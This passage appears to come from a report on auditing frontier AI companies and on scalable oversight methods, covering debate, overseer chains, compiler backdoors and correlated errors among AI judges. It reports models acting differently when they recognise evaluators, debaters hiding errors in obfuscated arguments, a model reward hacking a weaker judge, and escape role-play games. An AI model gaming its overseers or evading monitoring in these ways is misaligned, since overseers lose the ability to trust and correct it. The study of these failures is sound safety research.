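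In the spring the centre's role seemed to be growing. In May the government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their new models before release. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, quotes Chris Fall, then the centre's director, as calling "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential. In June Trump signed an order that provides for a government review of up to 30 days. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, industry objections delayed the signing. The reviews are voluntary. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August that the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework for them.

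By November the centre looked much weaker. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also has no permanent leader, according to the agency's article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A new director appointed in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

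The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed to the new task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". The question of the centre's independence remains unresolved. Some people think the new arrangement has an advantage, because a centre closer to the president might get more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Even if it spent its whole budget on the accord's six signatories, it would have less than $1.7 million for each.

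The account of the reporting line comes from two anonymous sources, but the vacancy and the missing reports are easier to confirm. The article does not allege that the White House has changed a finding. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. It might also be tempted to have the centre treat an unpopular company harshly.

Outsiders would now find it very hard to tell whether one of the centre's reports was false, because they can't check a report that isn't published. Economists could expose Argentina's false price index because the statistics office kept publishing it. Some of the secrecy may be justified, since a full report could show attackers what a model can help them do. The centre could avoid that danger by publishing a summary. The federal road safety agency, which ABC News uses as a comparison, publishes its crash test results.

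### METR and a small field

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. It says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. That policy removes the most obvious source of capture, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives still consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

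Some critics object to METR's personal and professional ties to AI developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR. Other critics object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many people in the movement regard advanced AI as a grave danger.

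METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. If so, the board seat is a poor reason to doubt that investigation, but it would be a conflict of interest in the next one. The simplest remedy would be for the investigator to take no part in further work on OpenAI.

These suspicions cannot all be right about the same report, because an evaluator loyal to OpenAI would tend to play down a danger, while one convinced that AI threatens humanity would tend to exaggerate it. Some of the critics also have a stake in the outcome. AI executives are criticizing people who may one day evaluate their companies, and the White House prefers the industry to police itself.

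AI companies and safety officials defend the ties by pointing out that the research community has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to test models. Experts are indeed scarce. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Hardly anyone can have learned enough to fill those positions without working at one of these companies or alongside people who do.

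Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are unavoidable in such a small field, but evaluators can disclose them and keep staff off cases that involve a spouse or a recent employer. Career prospects are harder to deal with, because someone who hopes to work for an AI company in a few years has a reason to soften their criticism of it now, even if someone else currently pays them.

METR also has no legal power to enter a company. It relies on cooperation, and a company that disliked one report could refuse it access the next time. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary disclosures also depend only on "their goodwill".

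The alternatives also have problems. Consultancies such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, so they face the same pressures as other paid auditors. Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. A competitor would look hard for faults, but it might exaggerate them or copy what it saw. Curi reports that some people think this is unlikely to happen because competition is so fierce.

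### What an auditor would have to see

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to confirm the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings.

The experts Krywko interviewed disagree with parts of this plan. Chiodo argues that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. But he expects evaluators with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks to become friends with the staff they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

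Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict, because the conversations an auditor needs can also lead to friendships. Short postings might help, although Gujarat's three-year limit did little by itself because the plants still chose their next auditors.

Anthropic would keep the right to remove legally privileged, proprietary or security-sensitive information from the published findings. Amodei wrote that the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that keeping this right defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial. A third party could settle disputes by reading both the full and published findings, but someone would have to choose that party too.

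AI auditors also face a difficulty that accountants do not, because the model may react to the auditor. In August Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported an experiment that changed only who the model was told it was talking to. When this was an employee of an AI company, the model's answers tended to be more cautious and its reasoning longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer ones.

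Chiodo's answer is to sample a model's work at times when it does not expect an observer. This resembles an unannounced inspection, and it would catch common faults. Rare ones are harder. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations, and that an auditor reads 1,000 chosen at random. The chance of finding even one case is

1 − 0.99999^1000 ≈ 0.01,

or 1%. If the model had ten million conversations a day, it would still do the dangerous thing about 100 times daily. Steinhardt has a different objection, that such sampling does not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor would therefore need both random samples and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and would have to assume that the model might recognise some of the tests.

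### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has the first American law requiring independent audits of frontier AI companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed it, as Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). California and New York have similar laws on AI safety, but neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

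From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer if that is later, it must hire an independent auditor every year. Unlike the accord, the law deals with several of the questions that decide whether an audit is worth anything:

- **Money.** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.
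- **Access.** The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.
- **Competence.** The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).
- **Publication.** The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A summary by the software vendor Carahsoft adds that a redacted report must appear as well, and that a copy goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

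The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The ban on payment by results removes one way the plants in Gujarat could influence their auditors, but a developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the following year. Because there are so few frontier developers, losing one contract could deprive an auditor of much of its income from this work.

The audit is also limited mainly to whether the developer has followed its own framework, the safety plan that the law makes it publish, and the report must describe how far the developer has complied (DLA Piper, 2026). A developer that promises little and delivers it could pass more easily than one that promises a lot and falls slightly short. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied", which leaves room for leniency.

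The reference to generally accepted standards may not restrict auditors much at first. Financial accounting has extensive standards of this kind, but Krywko reports that none exists for a rigorous audit of frontier AI. A newspaper column reprinted by Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, criticizes the law for describing a profession that does not exist. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). That would bring professional standards, but also the custom that the client pays the auditor.

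Employees may turn out to be as useful as the auditors. Under the same law, a large developer must let staff report concerns anonymously, update those who do every month, and give its directors a quarterly summary. Staff can also call a hotline at the attorney general's office. In Argentina, the first detailed evidence came from people who had worked at the statistics office, and in the Delve case it came from people who had worked for a client. An auditor who knows that employees can go to the state also takes a bigger risk by overlooking something those employees have all seen.

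### Government evaluators inside the companies

Congress could go further than Illinois. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft with a single Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

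Government evaluators would not need to please a company to keep their jobs, but they could still befriend its staff or hope to be hired by it, and they would answer to an administration. The recent history of CAISI, an evaluator in the Commerce Department, shows how quickly an administration can leave such a body without a leader. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would make it harder for an administration to weaken the evaluator.

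The schemes compare as follows. The last row is partly guesswork, because the draft may change.

| Scheme | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who can re-check the work | Who can remove the auditor | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | Nobody has this task | The company | Nothing is required |
| CAISSI | The administration | Taxpayers | Congress can ask questions | The administration | No research at present |
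| METR and similar groups | The group itself, if the company cooperates | Not frontier companies, according to METR | Other groups, if the company cooperates | The company, by refusing access | Whatever the group is free to publish |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The company | The company, whatever the result | Nobody has to, but state officials receive the report | The company, by hiring another the next year | A summary, and possibly a redacted report |
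| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Presumably taxpayers | Presumably Congress, through hearings | Presumably the government | Depends on the final text |

None of these schemes includes back-checks like Gujarat's. Illinois could probably add them most easily, since state officials will already have the reports. The state could pay a second team to repeat some of the tests, though it would need the legal power to send that team into the company.

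Certificate authorities also hire their own auditors, but they answer to the browser makers as well. AI companies currently have no such gatekeeper. Large customers could partly fill that role by refusing to buy a model without a satisfactory audit, but they would need to see the report, and the accord does not seem to entitle them to it.

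## AI systems that oversee other AI systems

People can check an AI system's work only while they can tell good work from bad. This is hard when a model writes a program too long for anyone to read, or a proof that few specialists can follow. Outside auditors of AI companies face the same difficulty. Scalable oversight is the search for ways for weaker but trusted overseers to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

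One proposed answer is an overseer hierarchy, in which people check one AI model, that model checks a stronger one, and so on. Like a chain of certificates, the hierarchy starts from a link that no earlier link has checked.

### How an overseer hierarchy works

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call the process nested scalable oversight. In outline, it works as follows:

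1. People test a fairly weak model on tasks they can judge for themselves, and decide to trust it.
2. The trusted model judges the work of a stronger model that nobody trusts yet.
3. The developer trains the stronger model to produce work that the overseer approves, and then treats it as trusted too.
4. The newly trusted model oversees a still stronger one. This continues until the chain reaches the system that people want to use but cannot judge.

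The scheme has three trust anchors. The first is the human judges, because every later verdict is supposed to extend theirs. The second is the initial trusted model, which people tested on tasks they could judge but which goes on to judge tasks they can't. The third is the developer, which chooses the overseers, writes their instructions, runs the training and usually reports the results.

The people and models that oversee an AI system can each fail in the same ways as a certificate authority. Tired judges may approve answers they have not read properly, an intruder could tamper with the overseeing model, and a developer in a hurry could pick the more lenient of two overseers.

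A failure is also harder to undo than on the web. A browser maker can remove a bad certificate authority with an update, but a model that learned from a bad overseer's verdicts keeps what it learned after the developer removes the overseer. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, warn that flaws in AI-written research can pass into newly trained models. People may never notice these flaws, and correcting them requires costly retraining.

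### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that a trusted model starts a chain of four steps, that each step succeeds 95% of the time, and that the steps fail independently. The whole chain then succeeds with probability

0.95^4 ≈ 0.81,

or 81%. For the chain as a whole to reach 95%, each step would have to succeed 98.7% of the time. Engels and colleagues add that a developer who repeats the process for each new generation of models takes the risk again each time. At 81% per round, the chance of getting through three rounds without a failure is 54%.

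Even 81% is too high, because it assumes that the first overseer is sound. If there is only an 80% chance of that, the figure falls to 0.8 × 0.81, or about 65%.

The developer might not notice the difference, because people can't judge the later models' work directly and the developer has to measure each model against the overseer that trained it. Suppose people mistakenly trust a first model that approves programs with a certain kind of security hole. The second model learns that such programs are acceptable, and trains the third to accept them too. Each step may still score 95%, and the developer may still calculate 81%, even though the last model has almost no chance of meeting the standard people had in mind.

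Dependence between the steps can also raise the chance of success. If all four steps could fail only together, from a single cause, the chain would succeed 95% of the time. But such a failure would give no warning, because no two levels would disagree. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between the steps could make errors larger or smaller, but their calculation leaves it out.

### Estimated success rates in four games

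To put numbers on single steps, Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games in which one side acts as the overseer and the other tries to defeat it. They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. If the opponent's rating is d points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

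Whether extra steps help depends on which side the game favours. Suppose that the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role. The formula then gives these chances that the whole chain succeeds, with the chance for each step in brackets:

| Number of steps | Game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage | Game favours neither side |
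|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% (76% each) | 6% (24% each) |
| 3 | 56% (82% each) | 3% (32% each) |

An intermediate model helps, at least up to a point, when overseeing is the easier job. Otherwise, a single step is best, because each extra step adds a contest that the overseer will probably lose.

For the four real games, the researchers calculated the success rate at a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each:

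| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that someone has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping, in a role-play | 9.4% |

The highest of the four rates, the one for debate, is the least impressive, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

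The researchers tested only single steps and calculated the results for full chains, so nobody has observed these chains succeeding or failing. The models were also instructed to act out deception. The figures are better evidence of how much the result depends on the task than of how likely any real hierarchy is to work.

More encouragingly, stronger models made better judges in Debate, but stronger debaters were no better at winning over the judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), however, suggest in *Confirmation bias* that since the questions stayed equally difficult throughout, the stronger judges may just have known more of the answers.

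### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, a person or another model, picks the winner. The developer trains the models to win. The method is meant to make honesty the best strategy, because lying convincingly should be harder than refuting a lie.

In a debate, the judge does not have to understand the whole question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first model explains the calculation line by line, and the opponent disputes only one line, which calls outside software. The first model cites that software's manual, and the opponent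 replies that the manual is for a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

Debate between AI systems fails as a method of oversight if a dishonest debater can hide an error where neither side can find it. The debater breaks a simple question into many difficult smaller claims, one of which is false. The honest opponent may know that one of the claims is false and still lose because it can't tell which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

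In prover-estimator debate, one model, the prover, still divides the question into smaller claims. The opposing model, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a claim and argue that the estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose that a dishonest prover makes 100 claims, one of them false, and that neither side knows which. The estimator might put each claim at 99%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

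0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

so the argument as a whole is unconvincing. To rescue it, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, and it can't do so reliably because it doesn't know where the error is either.

An honest prover with 100 true claims can also end up at 37% if each claim is rated 99% likely. It could show that each claim deserved 100%, but the difference may be too small for it to win. The method therefore works only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion.

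Their theorem guarantees that an honest prover can always win if it finds a stable way to divide the question into claims that it can settle. It also guarantees that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is not stable, with only about as much computing power as the prover. The method rejects a true answer if it has no stable argument, which is a safer mistake than accepting a false answer. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's six authors found and corrected the error.

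### What the theorem assumes about the judge

The theorem treats human judgement as an oracle, a source that returns the correct answer to any small question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recognise that real judgement is imprecise, and give this as one reason to distrust unstable arguments. But the proof does not cover a judge who repeatedly makes the same mistake, and training would reward a debater for finding and exploiting it.

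Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that debate also relies on one of the two models arguing for the right answer. They object that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model is honest. Developers also often use two copies of the same model as debaters, and these may well share a blind spot.

Guan and colleagues propose a method that does not require any model to be honest. The overseer saves the model's state after the model commits to an answer, and restores that state before each new question. The model then cannot remember the earlier questions, so it can't adjust a false story to fit them. The method fails if the model can store information somewhere the overseer does not reset.

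The method covers only results that stay the same when a small share of the judgements behind them is wrong. A false result must then rest on many false judgements, and a random sample will probably include one. If at least 5% of them have to be false, the chance that a sample of 60 misses them all is

0.95^60 ≈ 0.05.

Gujarat's back-checks of pollution readings relied on the same principle. In a test with handwritten digits, the overseer consulted the judge about 76 times, whereas repeating the largest calculation would have required about 67 million consultations. The judge was a simple program. If a human were the judge, occasional mistakes would do little harm, but a bias affecting a large share of the judgements could still change the result.

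### How people judge an AI's answer

In an early and promising experiment on human oversight, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered hard questions better than either the assistant or unaided people did. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered what they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to everything else, which works only while people know things that the model does not.

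Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that people knew little about. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the invented language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that answered three of the four correctly. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

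Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

The second experiment gave people more time and better pay. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers:

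1. estimated how likely each of the two answers was to be right;
2. read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time";
3. searched the internet for about 20 minutes, without using AI;
4. gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. About half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up to help them test its answer. Their final accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list.

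People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among freelancers who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may come to trust the conclusion too.

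Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, and two scored higher than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment. The group is too small to prove much, but its scores give no sign that the model's answer helped.

The models in both experiments are now old. A better model is right more often, so people have more reason to accept its answers but fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like. Recchia and colleagues expect a similar bias when people judge whether a powerful model is honest. The evaluators will know what the model claims about itself and will have seen it do well at other things, and their employer may want a favourable verdict.

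Debate can correct some of this bias. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. They arranged the groups so that about half of the participants started with a false belief. In the main test, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one of the two statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

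The improvement is real, but the judges are still weak, since guessing would give 50%. Their confidence was some guide to their accuracy. After a debate, people were at least 85% confident in only 28% of their judgements, and 75% of those were correct. A developer could keep only the confident judgements, but would then have no human verdict on most questions.

Above the first level of a hierarchy, the judges are AI models, and debate had mixed effects on their accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, so a persuasive debater had more opportunities to mislead them than to correct them.

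### The case for imperfect overseers

Optimists reply that checking work can be easier than doing it. Finding two large prime numbers whose product is a given number can take a computer years, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. If much of the work people want from AI is like this, an overseer can be considerably weaker than the system it checks.

The best evidence that weaker models can oversee stronger ones comes from tasks with a definite right answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the stronger model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed, and the weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In one pair, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles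 itself, while the stronger model could solve 62.5%. Adding the critic still made the judge clearly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

The critic helped in three of the five pairs, where judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. The judges in those pairs also checked less once they had a critic, and tended to summarise its assessment instead of testing it. With only five pairs, it is hard to say which problem mattered more. A developer can test for both before relying on a judge paired with a critic.

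Optimists also argue that an overseer can make mistakes and still improve the model it trains. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The weaker model could itself solve only 66.7% of the problems in the final test. With this judge alone, the trained model's accuracy rose to 72.6% but then fell, while its rewards kept rising. It was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, which researchers call reward hacking.

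The researchers then added a critic that earned more when the judge rejected the answer. Accuracy now reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. A model trained with the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. On tasks without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

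The result also depended on a word limit set by the developer. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour length. The researchers solved this by limiting critics to 150 words, though this can also cut short a good objection. They expect debate training to end in such exploitation unless the developer restricts the players. They could see that the judge was failing because they had the correct answers to compare with its verdicts. A developer without such answers would have to find these faults some other way.

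Judging work is not always easier than doing it, either. Recchia and colleagues cite research in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with a subtly faulty program, even when they could write a correct one from scratch. There may be no quick test for legal advice or a research plan, so the judge must rely mostly on how convincing the argument sounds.

### What AI companies do now

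Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Some companies may use them without disclosing it, but outsiders have no record of how well these methods work beyond experiments.

AI systems already check one another's work without such protocols. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. The person does not have to understand the result to approve it. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher wrote that staff had "no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs" of the company's Astra model. The researcher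 thought people had still been reading the code one or two model generations earlier.

This overseer hierarchy grew out of a shortage of time. The human judges at its start are reading less of the work, and nobody has verified that the models checking the work are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people intend. In the researcher's example, one copy of a model also checks another, so the overseer is as capable as the system it oversees but no more trustworthy.

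Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick an important piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the staff could not, work on it would stop until they could. This test would show whether anyone at the company still understands what they have approved, but not whether the models are sound.

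## Adding a check on the top overseer

Every overseer hierarchy has a person or model at the top whose verdicts nobody reviews. A developer can add a second overseer to check those verdicts, but this helps only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Programmers have long had the same problem with compilers, which translate the source code people write into the binary code computers run.

### Thompson's compiler

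Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a flaw in the C compiler that nobody could find by reading source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, planted it in four steps:

1. He changed the compiler's source code so that whenever the compiler translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that opened any user's account.
2. He added a second change. Whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it inserted both changes into the new copy.
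3. He compiled this source code and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both changes from the source code.

Anyone who read the source code would now find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from this clean source code would not help, because the installed compiler would do the rebuilding and put the flaw back. Similarly, a flawed AI overseer that trains its successor could pass on its flaws without anyone intending it.

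Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) says nobody ever did. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally removed the planted flaw while investigating. If so, a bug in the attack led to its removal.

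### Rebuilding with a second compiler

David Wheeler, a computer security researcher, developed a test for this attack from an idea that he credits to Henry Spencer, who posted it in 1998. The test requires the suspect compiler, its source code and an unrelated second compiler:

1. Compile the source code with the suspect compiler. The result should be identical to the suspect compiler, which confirms that it can reproduce itself.
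2. Compile the same source code with the second compiler. This produces an intermediate compiler.
3. Compile the source code again with the intermediate compiler.
4. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The intermediate compiler is normally a different file from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely translate a program in exactly the same way. But if the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, both files are translations of the same source code, so they should produce the same output from the same input. A match in step 4 therefore shows that the suspect compiler does what its source code specifies. A compiler with Thompson's flaw would fail the test, because the intermediate compiler would not contain the flaw and could not insert it into its output.

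The second compiler can be slow and lack features. Wheeler explains in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that it can even be malicious, as long as it does not tamper with this particular test. An attacker would have to corrupt every compiler that the defender uses, and the defender can choose them after the attack.

A match proves only that the source code and the compiler correspond, so someone still has to read the source code. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added usage-reporting code to people's programs, something his test would not typically detect.

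In Wheeler's test, two sound compilers lead to identical files, so any difference needs an explanation. AI overseers are harder to compare because they may disagree about a difficult research plan even when both are sound, and if they agree, they may both be wrong.

### Majority votes

Suppose that three AI overseers judge the same work and that each misses 10% of faults. If they err independently, a majority misses a fault with probability

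3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as the same gap in their training data, makes all three miss a fault together 5% of the time. Each still misses 10% overall, so in the other 95% of cases each misses about 5.3%. The majority now misses

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8%, about twice as many. A developer who tested the overseers one at a time would not see the difference, because each catches 90% of faults in both cases.

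The developer could instead require all three to approve. The table compares the rules, assuming each overseer also mistakenly rejects 10% of sound work, independently of the others.

| Rule | Faults missed, independent errors | Faults missed, shared cause | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% |

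Requiring unanimity rejects over a quarter of the sound work, whether the voters' errors are independent or have the shared cause. It is an excellent safeguard when the errors are independent, but with the shared cause it is barely safer than a majority vote, because no voting rule can catch a fault that every voter misses.

### When members may lie

An overseer might also lie, for instance because an intruder controls it. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to guarantee agreement when up to f of them may lie. A group therefore needs four members to tolerate one liar and seven to tolerate two.

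Three members are too few to cope with even one liar. Suppose A announces a verdict to B and C, who then tell each other what they heard. B hears "approve" from A, but C reports that A said "reject". B cannot tell whether A gave them different answers or C is lying.

With a fourth member, D, the three listeners (B, C and D) each collect three reports of A's verdict and follow the majority. If A is the liar, the others honestly pass on what they heard, so they all have the same three reports and reach the same decision. If C is the liar, B and D each still have two true reports, which form a majority.

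The proof assumes that messages arrive on time, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that honest members follow the agreed procedure. It also assumes that members cannot sign their messages. If they had signatures that nobody could forge, C could not invent a "reject" from A, and the group could have fewer members. A group of 2f + 1 could also be enough if a trusted person counted the votes and all the honest members reached the right verdict. In this setting, the group needs the extra members because it has no trusted counter.

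The limit on f is the hardest assumption to justify for AI overseers. Four copies of one model may share a hidden fault, and they would then agree on a false verdict. The theorem ensures that honest members agree, but they can still all be wrong.

### Language models share mistakes

Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures only the agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce. It also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly.

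Researchers had nine models mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The judges also favoured similar models from other families, so choosing a judge from another company may not remove the bias.

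Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This trend is awkward for oversight because people rely on AI judges most when they can no longer find a model's mistakes themselves.

Later studies estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

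*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second set of questions, the best model clearly beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%.

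Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. By the same measure, a panel of human annotators, presumably of the same size, was worth 5.8 independent judges.

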